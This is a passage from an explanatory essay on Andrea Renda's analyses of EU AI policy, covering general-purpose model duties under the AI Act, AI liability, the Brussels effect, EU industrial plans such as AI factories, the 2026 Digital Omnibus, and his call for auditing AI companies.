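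Engler and Renda also wanted to discourage firms from building high-risk products on a model available to them only through an API, which lets customers send queries and receive answers. These firms can't examine the model and must pay for every query, so thorough testing is difficult and expensive. Engler and Renda preferred developers to hand over the model itself, with documentation. They thought that publishing an open-source model should trigger no duties, and that the duties should fall on anyone who used it for a high-risk purpose.

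| Text | Duties of the model's developer | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Usually none | No special rule |
| Council draft, May 2022 | Many of the high-risk duties, with small and medium-sized firms exempt | Included |
| Engler and Renda, September 2022 | Information and cooperation, plus a voluntary code | Exempt |
| AI Act, 2024 | Documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; further duties for models with systemic risk | Exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |

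In all four, the firm that puts a high-risk system on the market has the high-risk duties.

The paper came out two months before ChatGPT. It still described general-purpose models as highly limited, and gave DeepMind's Gato, which could do 604 tasks, as an example from the top of the range. ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The 2022 paper's advice on APIs has held up worst. Companies offer most of the strongest models only through APIs, so following the advice would have kept those models out of many high-risk products or required developers to give away their most valuable asset.

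A deeper problem is that some dangers come from the model itself, whoever builds on it. If a model can help an amateur attack computer networks, there may be no responsible firm downstream to prevent it, and the developer is the cheapest cost avoider by Engler and Renda's own test. Bogucki and colleagues mention a similar warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a law aimed only at finished products gives firms further up the chain the wrong incentives. The Act's rules on systemic risk are a response to this kind of danger. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the journal version of his paper, Ebers objects from the other side that a special category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a risk-based law.

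For ordinary models, the Act came fairly close to Engler and Renda's proposal, except that it made the duty to inform customers binding. Their questions about modified systems remain open. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) still recommends that legislators clarify what the original provider owes a firm that modifies its system and becomes the new provider. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes separate categories for model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that, during work on later changes to the Act, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

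### Liability when something goes wrong

The AI Act sets requirements for firms to prevent harm, and civil liability rules determine who pays if harm occurs. The CEPS papers treat the two as parts of one system. Engler and Renda wanted legislators to consider who can best detect and reduce a risk when drafting both laws. They also wanted both laws to distinguish foreseeable use from misuse in the same way, because under EU product liability rules a producer is not liable for harm from misuse it could not have foreseen. Bogucki and colleagues thought liability rules might also cover harm from interacting systems, which the risk categories missed.

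Their paper also found a less obvious problem with incident reporting. Under the proposal, providers had to report a serious incident once they had established a causal link between their system and the incident. If an injured person could use that report to prove liability, providers would have a good reason not to look very hard for the link.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. The European Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, describes the proposal's two main tools. Courts could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and they would presume a causal link that the company could try to disprove. The proposal was milder than the strict liability for operators of high-risk systems that the Parliament had requested in 2020 and the form of strict liability that Renda's Task Force had recommended in 2019.

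The Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in 2025. This was reasonable, since the EU had just extended its product liability law to software and most of the AI Act did not yet apply. The Commission had already announced in February that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the directive's prospects were already poor before the speech. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

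The revised product liability law covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. Someone rejected for a job by a biased tool therefore still depends on national law and may struggle to prove what the software did. Shortly after the February announcement, CEPS published *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary that should not be counted as Renda's own view. It called the directive too cautious and asked for a directly applicable regulation, with joint liability extending to model developers and component suppliers. It argued that one set of rules would be cheaper for small firms than 27 national ones. That is plausible, but a small supplier could also be held liable for damage caused mostly by a much larger partner.

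### The Brussels effect and the United States

Many EU politicians expected the Act to set a standard for the world. This spread of EU rules abroad, known as the Brussels effect, can happen in two ways. Companies may sell one EU-compliant product everywhere because making two versions costs more, or other governments may copy the law. Renda and Engler cited the effect as a reason to align the Act's definition of AI with international ones, but admitted that they both doubted it would happen.

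For those doubts they refer readers to *Leveraging digital regulation for Strategic Autonomy*, a 2022 policy brief from FEPS, a centre-left foundation in Brussels. The brief concludes that the effect is real but exaggerated in public debate and may gradually weaken. It recommends that the EU build coalitions instead of making rules alone, and develop its own "semi-open technology stack". The second recommendation implies that EU rules have less influence abroad when the EU depends on others for the technology.

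Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the main case on the other side. Anderljung set it out in a debate with Engler that November, of which there is a transcript, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt*. Companies are likely to apply EU rules worldwide, he argued, if:

- multinational firms supply the product and the EU market for it is large
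- the EU's rules are stricter than others and the EU can enforce them
- customers go on buying the product despite the new requirements

Once a carmaker has changed its production to meet California's emission limits, it may as well sell the same car everywhere. Renda thought that medical devices fitted this pattern well and that large general-purpose models might too.

The disagreement was smaller than it looked. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler accepted that the law would affect AI systems around the world, and Anderljung wondered whether the two differed only in how they summarised their views. Political developments since then favour Renda's advice about coalitions. In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, Kamath and Teevan (2025) find that the effect is changing but has not ended, and recommend partnership over regulatory dominance. However, according to a CEPS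 commentary (2025), partner countries and even China still often emulate EU rules.

Renda co-directed the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of dialogues run by Brookings and CEPS between people from different sectors and countries. Meltzer and Tielemans (2022), in *The EU AI Act*, name it among the important platforms for international cooperation, alongside the OECD's work. According to his AI World profile, he also directed the Trade and Technology Dialogue, an EU-funded project that supported all ten working groups of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council for three years. The Council was the main official forum for EU-US coordination on technology policy. Euractiv's podcast description says Renda was involved in the Council's discussions of a code of conduct for AI, but how much he influenced them is unclear.

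The Council's ministers met for the last time under President Biden in April 2024, and the second Trump administration let the format lapse. Its work on AI survives mostly in documents: a joint roadmap for trustworthy AI, a list of shared terms, and the code of conduct, which the G7 took over and adopted in October 2023. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, in The Brussels Times, describes how many in Washington came to see the EU as a hostile regulator of American firms. The OECD, where Renda co-chaired an expert group on AI risk, still brings the two sides together.

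## Industrial policy and the simplification of EU digital law, up to 2026

Renda has argued since at least 2019 that the EU must build AI as well as regulate it. His time on the Commission's expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation (ESIR) strongly influenced his reasons. ESIR promoted "Industry 5.0", which the Commission launched in 2021 in response to "Industry 4.0", the slogan for automated and connected factories. Under Industry 5.0, a new technology counts as progress only if it serves workers and the environment.

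Renda judges AI in much the same way. In a podcast interview summarised in Funcas' *Europe's AI moment* (2025), he complained that less than 1% of the venture capital in AI had gone to sectors like energy, which badly need it, while most had gone to defence or speculative artificial general intelligence. He also criticised automation that lowers quality along with costs, such as chatbots that replace service staff. He warned that firms that automate entry-level work may later find no experienced workers to hire. Appeals to employers are unlikely to prevent this, because each firm saves on wages now, while the later shortage is spread across the whole industry.

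He connects the environmental aim with digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to run its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers. European electricity is expensive and advanced AI chips come from abroad, so AI that needed less of both would reduce emissions and dependence. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025) gives the example of RISC-V, an open processor standard that any company can use without a licence fee and that suits small, low-power devices. However, people may use AI more as it becomes cheaper and more efficient, so total energy use could still rise.

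### Connecting Europe's AI hubs

Renda first set out the industrial case in detail with the economist Pierre-Alexandre Balland, another ESIR member. In *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind*, Balland and Renda (2023) begin by arguing that Europe missed an opportunity in the first wave of commercial AI, because online platforms collected the data behind it and Europe's platforms were too small or too national to keep up. One was iWiW, a Hungarian social network that began almost two years before Facebook, signed up nearly every internet user in Hungary, and failed when Facebook arrived.

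They then measured how far Europe had fallen behind. Among 822 of the world's leading AI start-ups, US companies had received about 61% of the funding, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. The US share of international patent applications on AI was 34%, China's was 22% and the EU's was 11%. But the top start-ups in Paris had raised about as much as those in Boston. Silicon Valley and Beijing accounted for most of Europe's gap. Four regions, around London, Paris, Eindhoven and Munich, produced more than a quarter of European AI patent applications.

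But these hubs hardly worked with each other. When inventors in different regions shared an AI patent, they were usually in the same country. The Paris region had closer ties to Rhône-Alpes than to London. The strong link between Trier and Luxembourg was an exception, but the data locate inventors by where they live, so it may only reflect cross-border commuters.

Balland and Renda wanted the EU to find out what each hub does best, fund those strengths, and connect the hubs to each other and to European industry. They called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built together.

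Their evidence supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. The patents show that the hubs are separate, but not that this separation holds them back. Silicon Valley and Beijing each have enormous money and talent in one place, and it is uncertain whether several connected cities could match that. Airbus is an encouraging precedent, but an AI model can be out of date within months, whereas an aircraft design sells for decades.

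### One large European initiative

Renda (2024), in *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a much bigger programme. (He repeats the 6% funding share there as a figure for Europe including the UK. The 2023 paper gives it for the EU alone, so the later version makes Europe look weaker than it was.) Several plans for European AI already existed, and he thought they would work better together. His initiative mainly combines three:

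| Proposal | What it would add | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| "AI moonshot" from CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories | A central hub and a network of research centres, to develop alternatives to today's generative AI | €100 billion, 2024 to 2029 |
| "CERN for AI in science" from the Commission's scientific advisers | Computing power, cloud services and AI training for scientists | None |
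| Sovereign tech fund | Open digital infrastructure for public use, including digital IDs and payments | €10 billion |

His comparison also includes a €10 billion plan for an open European language model, a mission for generative AI, and his own 2019 idea of a "Mission IT". The combined initiative would aim for European science, industry and public services to be using trustworthy AI, as the High-Level Expert Group defined it, by 2035.

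Renda wanted to separate the initiative's governance from its leadership. Researchers, companies and other interested groups would all take part in governance, but a few entrepreneurial managers would run the programme, take calculated risks and fund several technical approaches at once. Research and testing would take place across Europe under central coordination. The organisation could be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU uses for research partnerships, or something new.

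Renda put the cost at €100 to €120 billion over seven years, or about €14 to €17 billion a year. The EU budget, national governments and private foundations could contribute. He doesn't explain the range, but CLAIRE's budget alone matches the lower end, and adding the tech fund and the language model gives the upper end.

Renda saw the political calendar as the most urgent threat. A new Commission was about to set its priorities, defence might take the money, and he expected the opportunity to close by early 2025. He also worried about:

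- national governments that each want their own champion
- the cost of reaching agreement among so many participants
- a deadline so distant that managers relax, or so close that research cannot deliver

A more basic difficulty, which Renda acknowledged, is that the existing proposals contain very little detail about which inventions would make AI trustworthy. He thought generative AI was unlikely to become trustworthy, partly because it makes things up and partly because US researchers seemed to have lost interest in reasoning. A possible alternative was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. This view has dated quickly, because generative models have since become far better at reasoning. A programme that assumed they couldn't might have funded the wrong technology. Funding several approaches would have given some protection against that.

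Renda also left the cost-benefit analysis for later. The paper lists questions the analysis must answer, such as what would happen without the initiative and whether a better alternative exists, but offers no estimates. He called it a scoping paper, which is a fair excuse, but it is still odd for a specialist in impact assessment to put the price at €100 billion before estimating the benefits.

### The AI factories

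Renda told Funcas that the Commission had picked up his idea in its Competitiveness Compass, its economic plan of January 2025. But the Commission's largest projects so far are for computing power. Its AI factories are supercomputing sites that start-ups and researchers can use, with up to 25,000 advanced chips each. It also plans up to five gigafactories, with at least 100,000 chips each.

Kyosovska and Renda examined the first 13 factories and found most of them far from the leading AI hubs. Only the sites in Sweden and Finland will have electricity prices comparable to those in the US and China. The factory regions don't cooperate with each other. Renda adds in a shorter piece, *The EU's sovereign AI plans*, that they lack even a fast fibre connection.

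No site could easily meet both of the paper's tests, because the hubs are in places like Paris and Munich and the cheap electricity is in the far north. Kyosovska and Renda partly concede this in their conclusion, accepting that computing sites and research centres can be in different places, as in the US. That weakens the complaint about distance, and the complaints about energy prices and missing connections are stronger.

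It would be hard to persuade national governments to accept the remedy. Kyosovska and Renda warn against "geographical balance", the EU's habit of spreading projects around its members. Renda makes the same point in *We cannot build Europe's digital future on national preferences*, an article from the Danish industry association IT-Branchen. But governments that help to pay for a factory usually expect to host one, and many would be reluctant to pay for computers in Finland.

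Kyosovska and Renda are also concerned about dependence on Nvidia, the US company that supplies most of the chips and the CUDA software that runs on them. They distinguish between control over data, control over operations, and the ability to keep operating without the supplier. In September 2025 the German software company SAP announced an agreement with OpenAI to run the service in Germany with German operators. They write that this should secure control over data and operations, but that the system might still stop working if the technology provider cut it off.

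Renda considers full technological independence impossible. He told Funcas that US companies provide over 80% of Europe's cloud services and develop about 95% of the AI models it uses. The factories paper therefore advises the EU to "buy American" for now and gradually "build European". In the meantime, the EU should buy chips from several suppliers, insist on open-source software at publicly funded sites, and require Nvidia to open CUDA to competitors on neutral terms. It is unclear how the EU could enforce that last condition. The paper says that the EU has virtually no alternative to foreign chips and very weak bargaining power, so Nvidia could refuse and probably still make the sale.

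### Where platform law fits

Opening CUDA would be similar to what the EU already requires of large online platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) makes the largest of them open parts of their services to competitors. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to act on illegal content and the biggest ones to also address wider risks to society.

Renda sees platform law partly as a way to help European AI. Balland and Renda hoped the DMA would give AI developers access to more data. They also wanted public bodies to use their legal powers to obtain data from companies and pass it on to smaller firms, so that government would work as a platform. Renda has applied a similar idea to the whole EU under the name "Single Market 2.0".

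Renda's concern about online content, which the DSA regulates, is also partly about sovereignty. Balland and Renda object that for two decades mostly non-European companies have decided, through recommender systems, what Europeans see online. Renda told Funcas that disinformation is the greatest risk from AI, and that civil society needs tools to examine algorithms. He and Balland conclude that "regulating is not enough" and that Europe needs AI of its own. European ownership alone would not solve the problem, since a European platform funded by advertising has the same incentive to keep people scrolling.

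### Applying and simplifying the AI Act

In 2024 Renda expected the AI Act to be difficult to apply, because trustworthiness means different things in different uses. He thought that researchers, companies and governments needed far more detailed guidance than they had. In August 2025 he told Funcas that many other countries had given up on regulating AI while the EU was still working on its law. He said that regulation does not kill innovation "when it's properly written", and that companies want better rules, not fewer. He also hoped that US deregulation would revive the Brussels effect, but three months later he and Kyosovska wrote that there was no such effect in digital policy.

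By then, pressure for lighter rules was strong. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on EU competitiveness. He blamed the technology sector for most of Europe's productivity gap with the US, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. He also named the AI Act as a burden on that sector, according to Lazaro Cabrera (2025) in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*. Draghi later called for the high-risk rules to be suspended, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

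In his papers, Renda agrees with much of this diagnosis, including the weak investment and the fragmented market, but he differs on what the law is for. He told Funcas that the Act is meant to build an "ecosystem of trust", while excellence requires investment, infrastructure, data and skills. If he is right, suspending the high-risk rules would save firms some money without giving them any of those things.

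The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council's final approval followed later that month, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main changes are:

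- *Later dates*: The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
- *Smaller organisations*: They have simpler obligations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes.
- *New bans*: The Act now prohibits "nudifier" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.
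- *Machinery*: Manufacturers no longer face overlapping safety rules. This could help firms like the one in DIGITALEUROPE's example, which gave up on an AI camera for its safety barriers.

Bonini (2025), in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that the Commission expected the changes to save businesses €5 billion. The 2021 study's figures imply a lower total cost for the Act in the EU over five years, so the €5 billion probably includes savings from changes to other laws in the same digital package.

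In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry thinks the EU's deregulation is too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. A briefing by Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) notes that several scholars also fear the Act could slow the use of AI. Raposo is right that the high-risk duties remain largely intact, which Parliament presents as an advantage. But the delay has some value, because firms could hardly prepare properly while the technical standards were missing.

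Lazaro Cabrera, by contrast, warned in June 2025, before the proposal, that deregulation was putting the Act at risk. The final text only partly supports her warning, because it keeps the high-risk duties and adds bans. But it delays those duties by 16 months, and until they begin, a job applicant rejected by a biased tool cannot rely on them. The delay also widens the exemption for systems already in use, since more systems will be on the market before the duties begin.

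A 2025 white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, introduced in reframe[Tech]'s *The AI Act and the Digital Package* (2025), finds that overlapping laws burden firms more than the Act itself. If so, later dates will not help much, because most of the overlaps will still be there in 2027. Of the four main changes, only the one on machinery clearly removes an overlap. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique raises a similar concern about the wider package in *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), where it warns that simpler procedures may not make up for the underlying complexity.

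The Bertelsmann finding fits Renda's position best. Detailed guidance for each use could help sort out the overlaps, as could cooperation between the AI Office and sectoral regulators, which he and Engler had proposed. His comments from 2024 and 2025 do not assess the Omnibus. The closest he comes is in the factories paper, published in the month of the proposal, where Kyosovska and Renda write that the EU is under heavy pressure to loosen its digital and green rules. They think this pressure, together with the EU's dependence on US technology, means giving up on a "European way" for the immediate future.

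### Auditing the AI companies

In September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%, Renda gave his view in the Euronews video *AI isn't a threat if kept 'under control and public', expert says* (2026). He said people had already built things that could kill everyone, and that "stupid technology" could do it too. He thought the main problem was that outsiders know too little about what happens inside companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He wanted much more auditing of these companies and more public research. He also called it a "very stupid way of programming AI to give it powers we cannot control".

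That last remark makes control sound like a choice programmers make. In practice, developers often discover what their models can do only after training them. This makes the danger harder to avoid than he suggests, but it also strengthens his case for audits, since a company's intentions are a poor guide to what its model will do. His emphasis has changed since 2022, when he and Engler wanted the makers of general-purpose models to do little more than inform and cooperate with their customers.
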